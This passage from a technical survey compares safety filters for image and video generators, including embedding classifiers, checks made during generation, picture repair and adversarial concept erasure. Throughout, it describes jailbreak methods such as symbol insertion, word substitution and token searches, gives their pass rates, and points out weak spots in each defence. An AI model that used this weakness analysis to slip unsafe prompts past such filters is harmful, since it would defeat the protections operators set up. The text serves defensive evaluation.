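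### SafeGuider and the end-of-text token

*SafeGuider* is simpler because it classifies only one vector from the embedding, that of the end-of-text token. The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 splits the prompt into tokens, adds a start token before them and an end-of-text token after them, and pads the sequence to 77 positions. Each position becomes a vector of 768 numbers, so every prompt yields a 77 × 768 matrix. A position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the end-of-text token can summarise the whole prompt because it follows all the words. *SafeGuider* measured the encoder's attention weights and found that, in every prompt tested, this token drew on the others more than any other position did.

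They also found that the end-of-text vectors of harmless and adversarial prompts form separate clusters. The maximum mean discrepancy from harmless prompts, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.993 for attacks that insert odd strings of symbols but only 0.496 for attacks that substitute innocent-looking words. Fluent attacks like these are closer to normal prompts and should be harder to detect.

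The classifier, which the paper calls a recogniser, is a three-layer network that turns the end-of-text vector into a safety score $p$ between 0 and 1. Its data consist of 9,275 harmless image captions, 8,585 word-substitution attacks and 2,000 symbol attacks, with about 80% for training and the rest for testing. The loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{harmless}}\log p_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N_{\text{adv}}}\sum_{\text{adversarial}}\log(1-p_i).$$

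The separate averages make little difference here because the two groups are nearly the same size, but they would matter for an operator with few examples of attacks.

SafeGuider sends a prompt with a safety score above 0.5 straight to the denoiser. For any other prompt, it looks for a safe version by deleting tokens. It first removes each token in turn and records the new safety score, which shows how much that token contributes to the problem. It then runs a beam search over combinations of deletions for up to 25 rounds, keeping the six best candidates after each. The search aims for a version with a safety score of at least 0.8 and an end-of-text vector whose cosine similarity to the original's is at least 0.5. The generator then makes an image from this shortened prompt.

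The table gives the share of sexual attack prompts that got past each classifier and the share of harmless prompts that it flagged. All the results, including those for GuardT2I and an open-source text classifier, come from the SafeGuider paper's own tests.

| Prompts | SafeGuider | GuardT2I | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack prompts that passed** | | | |
| Word substitution, same source as training | 2.05% | 26.33% | 37.88% |
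| Symbols, same source as training | 1.12% | 17.70% | 3.37% |
| Word substitution, unseen, written by people | 5.48% | 25.46% | 25.00% |
| Word substitution, unseen, automated | 2.78% | 6.50% | 6.67% |
| Symbols, first unseen set | 0.01% | 0.82% | 1.65% |
| Symbols, second unseen set | 0.46% | 11.01% | 14.68% |
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Captions, same source as training | 0.70% | 72.83% | 29.40% |
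| Captions, unseen source | 0.15% | 47.66% | 35.13% |

Some of these figures come from small samples. The rates for the first unseen symbol set suggest that it held 243 prompts, so 0.01% presumably means none. The paper calls these figures attack success rates, but for these three filters they count every prompt that passed, whether or not it produced a prohibited image, so the share of successful jailbreaks could be lower.

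SafeGuider clearly generalises better to new collections than the word-count filters did on chatbot prompts. However, its training data contained both families of attack, so the unseen sets only tested new methods within those families. The low false positive rates also need a better test, because all the harmless prompts were captions, which are short descriptions of photographs. People who use image generators often write long lists of styles, artists and lighting effects, and so do some attackers. The classifier may have partly learned to tell captions from this style of prompt. A test on harmless prompts from real users would show how much this matters.

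The figures for GuardT2I are much worse than those in its own paper. A competitor chose the threshold and the test data, and Yang and colleagues never claimed that one threshold would suit every kind of caption. Even so, GuardT2I blocked half or more of ordinary captions, which suggests that an operator would have to recalibrate the similarity check for each new source of prompts.

Editing a prompt is somewhat less safe than refusing it. SafeGuider's classifier caught 94.5% of the unseen attack prompts written by people, but after the edits, the images still contained about a sixth of the explicit content that an image detector had found without any defence. Across all six test sets of sexual prompts, the edits removed 82% to 93% of the explicit content. The whole process added an average of 12 seconds to a generation time of 65 seconds. Nearly all of the added time went to the search, which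 an operator who only needs to block prompts can leave out.

### InGuard's three stages

*InGuard*, published by a team at Alibaba in September 2026, also starts with a classifier on the embedding, but adds a correction for doubtful prompts and a detector that works during generation. None of these three parts changes the generator's weights.

The classifier averages the vectors of all the tokens, whereas SafeGuider uses only the last one. A small network then gives the prompt separate scores from 0 to 5 for pornography and gore, and a third output identifies five protected cartoon characters. The system blocks explicit prompts, passes harmless ones unchanged, and sends those in between to the correction stage.

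This correction, called SAGE, uses a fixed list of 34 concepts, 13 for pornography, 11 for gore and two for each character (its English and Chinese names). It encodes the relevant concepts and puts their vectors into the columns of a matrix $C$. The matrix

$$P_C = C(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}$$

then projects any vector onto the space that these concepts span, and $(I-P_C)$ keeps only what lies outside it. To find the words responsible, SAGE replaces each token in turn, encodes the prompt again and averages the result into a vector $p_{\setminus i}$. It calculates

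$$d_i = \lVert (I-P_C)\,p_{\setminus i} \rVert, \qquad r_i = \frac{d_i}{\operatorname{mean}_{j\ne i}\, d_j}.$$

If replacing a token moves the prompt further away from the concepts than replacing the others does, $r_i$ is above 1 and the token is suspect. SAGE then mixes the token's original vector $p_i$ with a cleaned version $\hat p_i$, from which it has removed the concept directions:

$$\tilde p_i = (1-\gamma_i)\,p_i + \gamma_i\,\hat p_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_i-(1+\alpha)}{\tau}\right)$$

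Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\alpha$ sets the threshold, and $\tau$, which has separate values above and below the threshold, controls how gradual the change is. SAGE builds on SAFREE, which either replaces a token's vector completely or leaves it unchanged.

The gradual version avoids abrupt errors near the threshold, but it also alters harmless words. For the generator FLUX.2-klein, SAGE uses $\alpha = 0$. A token with an average score has $r_i = 1$, so $\gamma_i = 0.5$ and the mix is half original, half cleaned. This is tolerable because SAGE only runs on prompts that the classifier has flagged, and because the cleaned vector of a harmless word may be close to the original.

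SAGE made the image safe for 29.9% to 67.6% of the flagged prompts that would otherwise have produced an unsafe one, depending on the generator, compared with 21.4% to 58.2% for SAFREE. SAGE did better on every generator and disturbed fewer harmless images, but it failed on at least 32% of these prompts, so InGuard needs another check after it.

That check takes place about halfway through generation. The generators in the test use flow matching, where a noisy latent $x_t$ lies on a straight line between pure noise at $t=0$ and the finished latent $x_1$ at $t=1$. The network predicts the direction $v$ along this line, so a rough estimate of the finished latent is available at any step:

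$$\hat x_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v$$

This takes no extra pass through the denoiser because $v$ is already known. An image classifier adapted to latents then checks the estimate. On Z-Image-Turbo, it runs after four of the nine steps. Across the five generators, its F1 score was 0.26 to 1.71 percentage points lower than that of a classifier run on the finished image. Stopping a generation saves 50% to 55.6% of the denoising steps. This saving doesn't account for the time taken by the classifiers or by SAGE, which has to encode a flagged prompt once more for every token.

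### The test on five generators

To test the whole system, the Alibaba team built RevGen, a benchmark of 10,000 prompts. A vision-language model described real internet pictures in English and Chinese so that a generator could recreate them. A language model then inserted cartoon characters into some of the harmless descriptions. The benchmark also contains harmless prompts close to the boundary, such as those describing a lookalike of a protected character or a companion from the same series. Another model, Qwen3.7-Plus, labelled the prompts and the generated images. People checked about 1,000 of the image labels and found more than 98% correct.

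The comparison system, or outer guardrail, combines a separate text classifier built on the language model mE5 with an image classifier that checks the finished picture. In the table, "safe" is the share of all requests that ended in a safe image or a block. "Disturbed" is the share of harmless requests that the system blocked or whose image no longer matched the prompt.

| Generator | No guardrail: safe | Outer guardrail: safe / disturbed | InGuard: safe / disturbed |
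|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 50.97% | 98.18% / 9.93% | 98.23% / 2.63% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 47.66% | 98.76% / 10.63% | 98.78% / 4.52% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 44.26% | 97.90% / 9.33% | 97.90% / 3.51% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 56.72% | 97.02% / 10.05% | 98.59% / 2.81% |
| InternVL-U | 48.24% | 97.86% / 9.45% | 98.15% / 3.14% |

InGuard's safety rate of 97.9–98.8% is close to the outer guardrail's, except on FLUX.2-klein. Its main improvement is that it disturbs 57.5–73.5% fewer harmless requests. It also adds only about 100 million parameters, compared with the outer guardrail's 370.6 million. Both systems use an image classifier of the same size, so this difference comes almost entirely from dropping mE5.

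It is less clear how much of the fall in disturbance comes from the shared representation. The outer guardrail blocks pornography prompts from level 3 and gore prompts from level 2. InGuard blocks pornography prompts only from level 5, and gore prompts from a level that varies between 2 and 5. It sends borderline prompts to SAGE, and many of these still get an image where the outer guardrail would refuse them. A separate text classifier could also have a middle category and use a language model to rewrite those prompts. The paper acknowledges that it did not match the thresholds or isolate the effect of each part.

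RevGen also doesn't test jailbreaks, because its prompts are direct, undisguised descriptions of pictures, and the paper leaves adversarial rewriting to future work. The correction depends on the classifier, because a risky prompt graded as harmless never reaches SAGE. It also depends on the 34 concepts, which cover three kinds of content and leave out others, such as hate and privacy. The third output can name only one character per prompt, so a scene with two protected characters may be corrected for only one of them. The detector can catch some of these failures, but it was trained on the same three kinds of content.

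### How much comes from sharing the representation

InGuard's classifier graded prompts more accurately than the separate classifiers. Its accuracy for pornography was between 93.0% and 93.8%, compared with 90.7% for mE5, and it wrongly flagged 3.8–6.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 8.0%. But the text encoders in these generators include language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, while the mE5 classifier has 282 million. A large model usually represents text better than a small one, whether or not a generator uses it. Separating the effect of size from the effect of sharing the generator's encoder would require testing the classifier on embeddings from an equally large model that the generator doesn't use. The distinction may not matter much to an operator, since the generator already runs the large encoder and the classifier can reuse its embedding.

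The generator's embedding was also no better than mE5's at predicting whether the finished image would be safe. InGuard's classifier flagged between 35% and 47% of the requests that would have produced a safe image, and the figures for mE5 were almost identical. Both classifiers had learned from labels on prompts, not images, and many risky prompts don't produce a prohibited image. Training on what each generator produced might make better use of the embedding, but the embedding would still contain only the encoder's representation of the prompt, not what the denoiser adds.

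The strongest argument for sharing the representation is that it makes evading the classifier conflict with producing the prohibited image. An attacker can get past a separate text filter by changing the wording and keeping the generator's embedding. If the classifier uses that embedding, the attacker has to change it, which tends to change the picture too. GuardT2I and SafeGuider both tested this with attacks that had full knowledge of the defence. Attacks on GuardT2I succeeded in at most 16% of attempts, or 24% with twice the search time, and attacks on SafeGuider succeeded in at most 1.84%. When the attack on SafeGuider aimed only at evasion, 7.34% of the prompts passed, but only 13.33% of those still produced a prohibited image. However, each team designed the attack on its own defence, and a more determined outsider might do better.

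The conflict is also weaker if the classifier uses only part of the embedding. The denoiser's attention layers receive all 77 vectors, but SafeGuider classifies only one. InGuard averages over every token, so each one has little weight in a long prompt. Latent Guard and GuardT2I use attention to pick out the relevant parts, which may suit long prompts better. None of the four papers compares these choices under the same attack.

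### When the text encoder changes

A classifier trained on one encoder's embeddings can't simply be reused with another encoder. If the new vectors have a different length, the classifier won't run. If the length is the same, it will run but its scores may be meaningless, which is more dangerous because there is no visible error. Retraining the text encoder to resist attacks can also make the scores meaningless. A separate text filter keeps working when the encoder is replaced or retrained.

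Retraining a small prompt classifier is quick. Latent Guard's layer took about 30 minutes on one consumer graphics card. SafeGuider was also adapted to FLUX.1, which has two text encoders. The classifier for the CLIP encoder could be reused, but the T5 encoder required compressing the vectors from 4,096 numbers to 1,024 and training again. The new version let through 6.44% of the sexual prompts written by people, compared with 5.48% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. SafeGuider also suggests running CLIP separately for generators whose encoder is inaccessible, but the classifier then no longer uses the generator's own embedding, which brings back the original mismatch.

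InGuard takes more work to move to a new generator, because its detector needs that generator's latents as well as embeddings. InGuard trained the detector on up to 50,000 latents per generator. Each latent takes 5 to 28 seconds to produce, so 50,000 would take a single graphics card about three days with the fastest of the five generators and sixteen days with the slowest. The operator also has to retune the thresholds and correction strength, which differ between generators.

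All four systems were tested only on still images. Video generators such as Wan also have a text encoder, so a prompt classifier trained on Wan's umT5 embeddings could work the same way. The Alibaba team names video as a next step for its detector, which would then have to judge an estimate of a whole clip instead of a single picture.

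## Can a check during or after generation catch what the prompt check missed?

The classifiers described so far all run before the denoiser produces anything. A later check can catch some of what they miss, but its accuracy and the computation it needs depend on when it runs and, for video, which frames it examines.

### Classifying a finished image

An output classifier usually starts from the image embedding of a pretrained model such as CLIP. Stable Diffusion's built-in filter only compares this embedding with a list of concepts. *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation* (Pang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes a later design that leaves CLIP unchanged and trains a small extra layer on labelled images.

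Training a classifier seems to help. Muneer and Woo (2025), in *Towards Safe Synthetic Image Generation On the Web*, compared several classifiers on prompts written by people. A trained classifier with several outputs found 79% of the unsafe examples, and 12% of its flags were wrong, compared with 52% and 40% for existing safety filters.

Muneer and Woo's own classifier checks the prompt along with the image, which can help with pictures that are ambiguous on their own. It encodes the two with CLIP's text and image encoders and combines them in an attention layer. This layer takes its queries from the prompt and its keys and values from the image, so it gives most weight to the parts of the picture that match the words. A final layer labels the pair safe or unsafe. The classifier caught 93% of the unsafe examples, and 15% of the examples it flagged were safe.

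Its most striking result is on an attack that alters both text and images. Only 2.2% of single attempts got past the joint classifier, compared with 54% to 75% for three filters that take only one input. But the joint classifier's training data, a million pairs of prompts and images, included 20,000 examples altered with the same attack, while the other three filters predate the attack. On attacks that changed only the text, the joint classifier didn't always do better than the older filters.

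Using the prompt also has a disadvantage, because the attacker writes it. Most of the unsafe training images came with prompts that openly described them, so the classifier may have learned to treat an image as less suspicious when its prompt looks innocent. A jailbreak prompt would exploit this. An operator could guard against it by also running an image-only classifier.

### Which frames to check

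The simplest way to check a video is to run an image classifier on some of its frames. Suppose a clip has 120 frames, six consecutive ones are unsafe, and the operator checks ten. If the ten are evenly spaced, they are 12 frames apart. With a random starting point, six of the 12 possible starts put a checked frame inside the unsafe run, so the chance of a hit is 50%. If the operator instead draws ten different frames at random, the chance is

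$$1-\frac{\binom{114}{10}}{\binom{120}{10}} \approx 0.41 .$$

Random draws do worse because they sometimes fall close together and leave long gaps elsewhere. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of frames. Its last column assumes that the classifier has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless frame, and that a single flag blocks the clip.

| Frames checked | Hit, evenly spaced | Hit, drawn at random | Harmless clips blocked |
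|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 23% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 50% | 41% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 100% | 67% | 18.2% |

Twenty evenly spaced frames always include at least one from the unsafe run, because the gap between them is no longer than the run. The classifier must also recognise that frame as unsafe. If it recognises 90% of unsafe frames, ten evenly spaced frames catch the clip 45% of the time. The false-positive figures in the last column are probably too high, because neighbouring frames look alike and the classifier tends to wrongly flag all of them or none. Checking more frames still raises the chance of a false alarm.

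Evenly spaced sampling loses its advantage when the unsafe frames are scattered, as Liang and colleagues found they often were. In the worst case, six single frames lie exactly 12 apart, and only one of the 12 possible starting frames leads to finding any of them. Random draws have a 41% chance of finding at least one, since they don't depend on the arrangement. A reasonable compromise is to draw one random frame from each block of 12. This finds the unbroken run 44% to 50% of the time, depending on where it falls, and the scattered frames about 41% of the time.

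The classifier needs several frames together to detect temporal risk, which no single frame shows. Pang and colleagues used VideoMAE, a pretrained video model that takes a stack of frames as a single input.

### Captions and multimodal reviewers

The operator can also have a captioning model describe the clip and then run a text classifier on the description. This allows the operator to reuse an existing text filter, and the attacker's careful wording no longer matters because the caption is based on the clip. If the captioning model takes several frames in order, the caption can also cover an action that no single frame shows. As with summarising a prompt, the text classifier can't detect anything that the caption leaves out. A caption for a street scene may well omit a small logo or something that happens in the background.

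A multimodal language model can combine both steps. The operator gives it the frames and a written policy and asks whether the frames violate the policy. The operator can then change the policy by editing the text instead of retraining a classifier. But the operator has to run a large model on every clip, and the model can still miss unsafe content if the sampled frames don't include it.

The verdicts also depend heavily on the model and the instructions. To choose a model for labelling training images, Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026), in *GuardPaint*, tried five on difficult cases such as swimwear, contact sports and classical nude sculpture. Qwen2.5-VL flagged too many harmless images under basic instructions. Asking it to reason step by step led to contradictory labels, and a majority vote over repeated answers didn't correct its systematic errors. ShieldGemma, a model made for moderation,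 missed many unsafe images. InternVL-3.5 did best with short definitions tied to visible evidence, for example that swimwear is safe and that violence requires visible harm or weapons in use. The researchers compared the models by inspection, published no error rates, and used only still images.

### Latent Variable Defense

All of these checks wait for the finished output. Pang and colleagues' Latent Variable Defense (LVD) instead checks the video while the generator is still removing noise. Like InGuard's detector, it works from an estimate of the finished latent. For a generator that predicts the noise $\epsilon_\theta$ in a latent $z_t$, this estimate is

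$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$, a number between 0 and 1, is set by the noise schedule and grows as the noise decreases. Early estimates are blurred but may already show the outline of the scene. LVD decodes the estimate into frames, and a classifier built on VideoMAE labels them. Each of the 50 denoising steps has its own classifier, because an estimate at step 2 looks very different from one at step 20.

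The classifiers then vote. LVD considers only the first $\eta$ steps and blocks the video if at least a share $\lambda$ of the votes are "unsafe":

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\eta} s_i \ge \lambda\,\eta$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the $i$-th classifier labels the video unsafe, and 0 otherwise. With five steps, the best results came from requiring all five votes to be "unsafe". With 20 steps, they came from $\lambda = 0.6$, or 12 votes, since requiring all 20 would let an unsafe video through after one mistaken "safe" vote.

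The training videos came from prompts that earlier studies had used to test image generators. Participants in an online survey labelled 2,112 clips from the generator MagicTime, and 937 counted as unsafe. Pang and colleagues then annotated the clips from two other open generators themselves. A clip can belong to several categories, and the largest in the MagicTime set is "distorted or weird", with 590 clips, while the smallest is "political", with 39. Many services would have no reason to block a video for being weird, so the overall figures only partly measure what an operator needs.

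The table shows the share of unsafe clips caught, the share of harmless clips flagged, and the accuracy on equal numbers of unsafe and harmless clips. The last column gives the results for a single VideoMAE classifier that checks the finished clip.

| Generator | LVD after 5 steps | LVD after 20 steps | Finished clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagicTime | 87% / 5% / 0.91 | 99% / 2% / 0.99 | 98% / 44% / 0.77 |
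| AnimateDiff | 85% / 3% / 0.91 | 95% / 12% / 0.92 | 95% / 32% / 0.82 |
| VideoCrafter | 75% / 7% / 0.84 | 94% / 13% / 0.91 | 95% / 35% / 0.80 |

LVD's best-known figures, accuracies of 0.99, 0.92 and 0.91 and a tenfold saving, come from different settings. The accuracies require 20 of the 50 denoising steps, which reduces the saving to two and a half times. The tenfold saving requires stopping after five steps, when LVD misses between an eighth and a quarter of the unsafe clips. It also seems to count only denoising steps, not the time spent decoding the estimates and running the classifiers. Pang and colleagues apparently chose $\lambda$ on the same clips they used to report accuracy, so the accuracies are somewhat optimistic.

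Surprisingly, the classifier that checked the finished clip did worse than LVD, which checks blurred early estimates, probably because LVD takes a vote among several classifiers. After one step, when LVD also has only one classifier, it wrongly flagged 32%, 27% and 46% of harmless clips, about as many as the finished-clip classifier. Several classifiers voting on the finished clip, or one with a stricter threshold, might have done as well as LVD.

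Pang and colleagues also tested LVD on jailbreak prompts from four versions of an automated token search, with 74 to 156 prompts for each version. It caught 91% to 99% of the unsafe videos after 20 steps, and 81% to 92% after five. This is encouraging, because the search was designed to get prompts past safety filters. But the search wasn't tuned against LVD, which doesn't use the prompt's wording, so the test shows only that LVD can still catch most unsafe videos when the prompt is disguised.

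LVD's results vary more for the two generators that can start from a picture instead of a prompt. Pang and colleagues gave both generators unsafe pictures without retraining the classifiers. With 12 of 20 votes required, LVD caught 97% of the unsafe videos from VideoCrafter and 87% from AnimateDiff. With the five-step setting that gives the tenfold saving, it caught 78% and 48%. Requiring only three of the five votes raised these figures to 100% and 92%, but at that setting LVD also flags 35% and 28% of harmless text-to-video clips.

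The classifiers have to be trained again for each generator. Pang and colleagues trained 50 for each of five categories, or 250 per generator. Each took just under ten minutes, for a total of up to 42 hours, although an operator who stops at step 20 needs only 100 classifiers. VideoCrafter needed more steps than the other two generators because its early estimates didn't show recognisable objects. A cut-off chosen for one generator may therefore not suit another.

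### Using the guidance signal

A method from October 2026 avoids decoding altogether. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, use a calculation that many image generators already make, called classifier-free guidance. At each step, the generator runs the denoiser once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and then exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + w\,(\epsilon_p-\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

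Here $\epsilon_p$ and $\epsilon_\varnothing$ are the two noise predictions, and $w$, often about 7, controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. Li and colleagues take the values inside one middle layer of the network, $H^p_t$ and $H^\varnothing_t$, and subtract them:

$$D_t = H^p_t - H^\varnothing_t$$

Both runs start from the same noisy latent, so the difference between them isolates the prompt's effect on the denoiser. For each channel of the layer, the method computes the difference's mean over all image positions and its root mean square, which measures the size of the effect regardless of sign. It does this at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, compresses the results to 128 values, and classifies them with logistic regression, a weighted sum with a threshold. Each generator and each kind of content needs its own detector, but 144 unsafe and 256 harmless examples are enough to train one,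 and none of them are attack prompts.

The threshold comes from another 200 harmless prompts. After step 15, the method counts how many of these scored at least as high as the new prompt. If $k$ of them did, it stops the generation when

$$\frac{1+k}{201} \le 0.075,$$

that is, when $k$ is 14 or less. If future harmless prompts resemble the 200, this rule should stop at most 7.5% of them on average.

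Li and colleagues tested five image generators on eight collections of unsafe prompts about nudity and violence, including four of adversarial prompts. They set every detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. The guidance method then caught between 92.4% and 95.8% of unsafe prompts on average, depending on the generator. The best competitor on each generator, always another method that works during generation, caught 77.6% to 90.8%. Latent Guard and GuardT2I, which use the prompt's embedding, each caught about 40% on average. A later check could therefore probably catch many of the prompts that an embedding classifier misses, though Li and colleagues didn't test the two in sequence.

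The comparison isn't entirely even, because Latent Guard and GuardT2I came from other research groups with their own training data and concept lists, while Li and colleagues trained a detector for exactly the two kinds of content under test. Li and colleagues also count a prompt as unsafe whether or not it would have produced a prohibited picture. In that respect their method is still a prompt classifier, but it uses the denoiser's response instead of the text encoder's.

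With the threshold from the 200 calibration prompts, the method stopped 4.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. Versions that used only one of the three steps stopped between 10.4% and 15.9%, well above the intended 7.5%, which suggests that the calibration prompts weren't fully representative. On harmless prompts written to resemble unsafe ones, the full method stopped 5.3% with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, while GuardT2I stopped 32.5% and 26.1%. Before this test, Li and colleagues had adapted their detector with 200 prompts from the same benchmark. The adapted version may also miss more unsafe prompts, but they don't report its detection rate.

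Stopping after step 15 cut the time of a blocked generation by 61% to 72%, for example from 62 to 23 seconds on Z-Image. The method only works if the generator runs the denoiser twice per step, because it measures the difference between the two runs. Many fast generators have been trained to do without the second run. Li and colleagues tested only still images, and none of the attacks were adaptive.

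### Repairing the picture

GuardPaint, published in August 2026, tries to repair an unsafe picture rather than discard it. Dhoot and colleagues found that coherent shapes usually appear only after 70% to 80% of the denoising, so their recommended setting checks just the last two steps. At each step, GuardPaint decodes the latent, and an image classifier called the auditor labels the picture as safe, nudity or violence. If the picture is safe, generation continues. Otherwise, the auditor marks the riskiest 15% of the image, and a separate model generates five alternative versions of that region.

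The auditor then scores each replacement $i$ for safety $S_i$, visual quality $P_i$ and faithfulness to the prompt $F_i$, and a fourth score, $B_i$, measures how well it suppresses the unsafe content. The replacement's value is

$$u_i = \max(S_i-S_0-0.01,\,0)\cdot \mathbf 1[P_i\ge\tau_P]\cdot\mathbf 1[F_i\ge\tau_F]\cdot B_i$$

where $S_0$ is the safety score of the unedited picture and $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The replacement with the highest value goes back into the latent. If all five have a value of zero, GuardPaint leaves the picture as it was. This protects harmless pictures from bad edits, but it also means that an unsafe picture gets through when no repair is good enough. An operator would want to block the image in that case.

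Dhoot and colleagues tested GuardPaint against five kinds of black-box attack. The largest reductions they describe were on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the ASR fell from 8.25% to 1.94% for prompts rewritten by a language model and from 7.00% to 1.79% for a token search. The ASR for the same token search fell only from 8.25% to 6.99% on the newer FLUX.1-dev, where the generator partly painted over some repairs in later steps. They took the undefended rates from a published benchmark instead of measuring them again, and those rates are so low that small differences in the set-up could matter.

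The main evidence on false positives is a test of the auditor alone. The auditor correctly labelled 97% of safe images, 78% of images with nudity and 89% of images with violence. The real error rates are probably higher, because Dhoot and colleagues had removed borderline images from the data and another model had supplied the labels. A false alarm does less harm with this method than with the others, because the user still gets a picture, which may be edited only slightly or not at all. However, each checked step that triggers a repair adds seven to eight seconds on the older generators and about 20 seconds on FLUX.1-dev.

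### Early or late

The table below lists these checks in the order in which they produce a result. The error rates come from different tests, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Check | Decision after | Denoising saved on a block | Errors on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LVD, short version | 5 of 50 steps | 90% | 3–7% flagged |
| Guidance signal | 15 of 50 steps | 70% | 4% flagged; 5–8% of those close to the boundary |
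| LVD, long version | 20 of 50 steps | 60% | 2–13% flagged |
| GuardPaint | Last two steps | None, and repairs add time | 3% of safe images mislabelled |
| VideoMAE on the finished clip | All steps | None | 32–44% flagged |

The savings apply only to generations that the check stops. If a service blocks a share $b$ of its requests after $h$ of $T$ steps, it saves

$$b\left(1-\frac{h}{T}\right)$$

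of its total denoising work. A service that blocks 2% of requests after five of 50 steps saves 1.8%. LVD has to decode and classify five estimates for every request, including the harmless ones, so it saves compute overall only if this takes less than 1.8% of the average generation. The guidance method has an advantage here because the generator has already calculated nearly everything it needs. Early stopping saves much more when one user submits hundreds of attempts, most of which the check will block.

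Some of the stopped generations will be harmless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests to AnimateDiff would produce an unsafe video. At the rates measured after five steps, LVD would stop eight or nine of these and about 30 harmless ones. An early stop leaves the operator no finished clip to review, so a user who appeals can only ask for the whole generation to run again. A service could treat the early result as a warning and let doubtful generations finish, so that a slower and more accurate check can decide, but it would not save computation on those requests.

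An early check has less information than a late one, but it may lose little accuracy on content that depends on the overall scene. InGuard's detector, run halfway through generation, was nearly as accurate as a classifier on the finished image. Fine detail forms last, so a late check should have a larger advantage for small logos, written text or a recognisable face, though none of these studies tested that.

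Combining a check during generation with one on the finished clip helps most when the earlier check covers few steps. Pang and colleagues averaged LVD's output with that of the finished-clip classifier. With ten steps of LVD, this raised accuracy from 0.83 to 0.89 on VideoCrafter and from 0.92 to 0.94 on MagicTime, but did not improve it on AnimateDiff. With 20 steps, adding the finished-clip classifier did not improve accuracy on any of the three.

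## How does adversarial training make an image generator harder to jailbreak?

The defences described so far leave the generator's weights unchanged. Concept erasure changes them to remove unwanted content. It usually works on prompts that ask for that content directly, but jailbreak prompts often bring it back. Adversarial training is meant to prevent this.

### What plain erasure leaves behind

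Many later methods build on ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023. The developer needs no pictures of the concept, only a prompt $c_e$ that names it. A frozen copy of the original generator, with weights $\theta_0$, serves as the reference, and the developer trains a second copy with weights $\theta$. Let $\epsilon_\theta(z_t\mid c)$ be the noise that the generator with weights $\theta$ predicts in the noisy latent $z_t$ when it receives the prompt $c$, and let $\varnothing$ be the empty prompt. ESD first calculates a target from the frozen copy:

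$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t\mid\varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t\mid c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t\mid\varnothing)\big]$$

The bracket is the concept's effect on the prediction, and $\eta$ sets how strongly ESD reverses it. Classifier-free guidance adds the same kind of difference instead of subtracting it. If the frozen copy predicts 0.2 at some position with the empty prompt and 0.5 with the concept, the concept's effect is +0.3, and with $\eta = 1$ the target is −0.1. Training then minimises

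$$\ell_{\text{erase}}(\theta, c) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t\mid c)-\epsilon_{\text{target}}\rVert^2$$

with $c = c_e$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over latents and noise levels.

This loss involves only one prompt, so other prompts that lead to the same kind of picture change only as a side effect. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured that side effect on five related words. After ESD erased "nudity", the noise predictions for that word and its closest synonym had changed a lot, but those for three looser terms had hardly changed. The erased model still produced nudity for 20% of the unmodified test prompts. With UnlearnDiffAtk, a white-box token search that researchers often use to test erased models, the ASR was 76%.

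### Two nested problems

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, introduced AdvUnlearn, which puts the search for such prompts inside the training. An earlier method, Receler, had used adversarial training on small add-on modules in the denoiser, but AdvUnlearn was the first systematic study of the approach. It solves two problems, one inside the other. The inner problem is to find the input that best restores the concept in the current model:

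$$c^{*} = \arg\min_{c' \in N(c_e)} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t\mid c')-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t\mid c_e)\rVert^2$$

Here $N(c_e)$ is the set of inputs that differ from $c_e$ in only a few tokens. The loss is small when the partly erased model, given $c'$, predicts the same noise as the original model did for the concept itself. The outer problem is to change the weights so that $c^{*}$ stops working:

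$$\min_\theta\; \ell_{\text{erase}}(\theta, c^{*}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c\in C}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t\mid\tilde c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t\mid\tilde c)\rVert^2$$

The second term keeps training from degrading ordinary images. It grows as the trained model's prediction for a prompt $\tilde c$ from $C$, a set of harmless prompts, moves further from the original model's. The weight $\gamma$ controls how much this term counts relative to erasure.

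In each of 1,000 iterations, AdvUnlearn places a random vector in front of the erased concept's token embeddings and adjusts it over 30 gradient steps to restore the concept. It then makes one small change to the weights and starts a new search, because the old vector may no longer work. Adversarial training of a prompt classifier also alternates between searching and updating, but it has to search over wordings. AdvUnlearn can follow the gradient because it searches over continuous vectors, which don't have to match text that a person could type.

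### Protecting ordinary images

The first version of the method had no protective term. It reduced the ASR of UnlearnDiffAtk from 73.24% with ESD to 43.48%, but ordinary pictures became visibly worse. Their FID rose from 18.18 to 26.48. (FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, is the still-image counterpart of FVD and compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better.)

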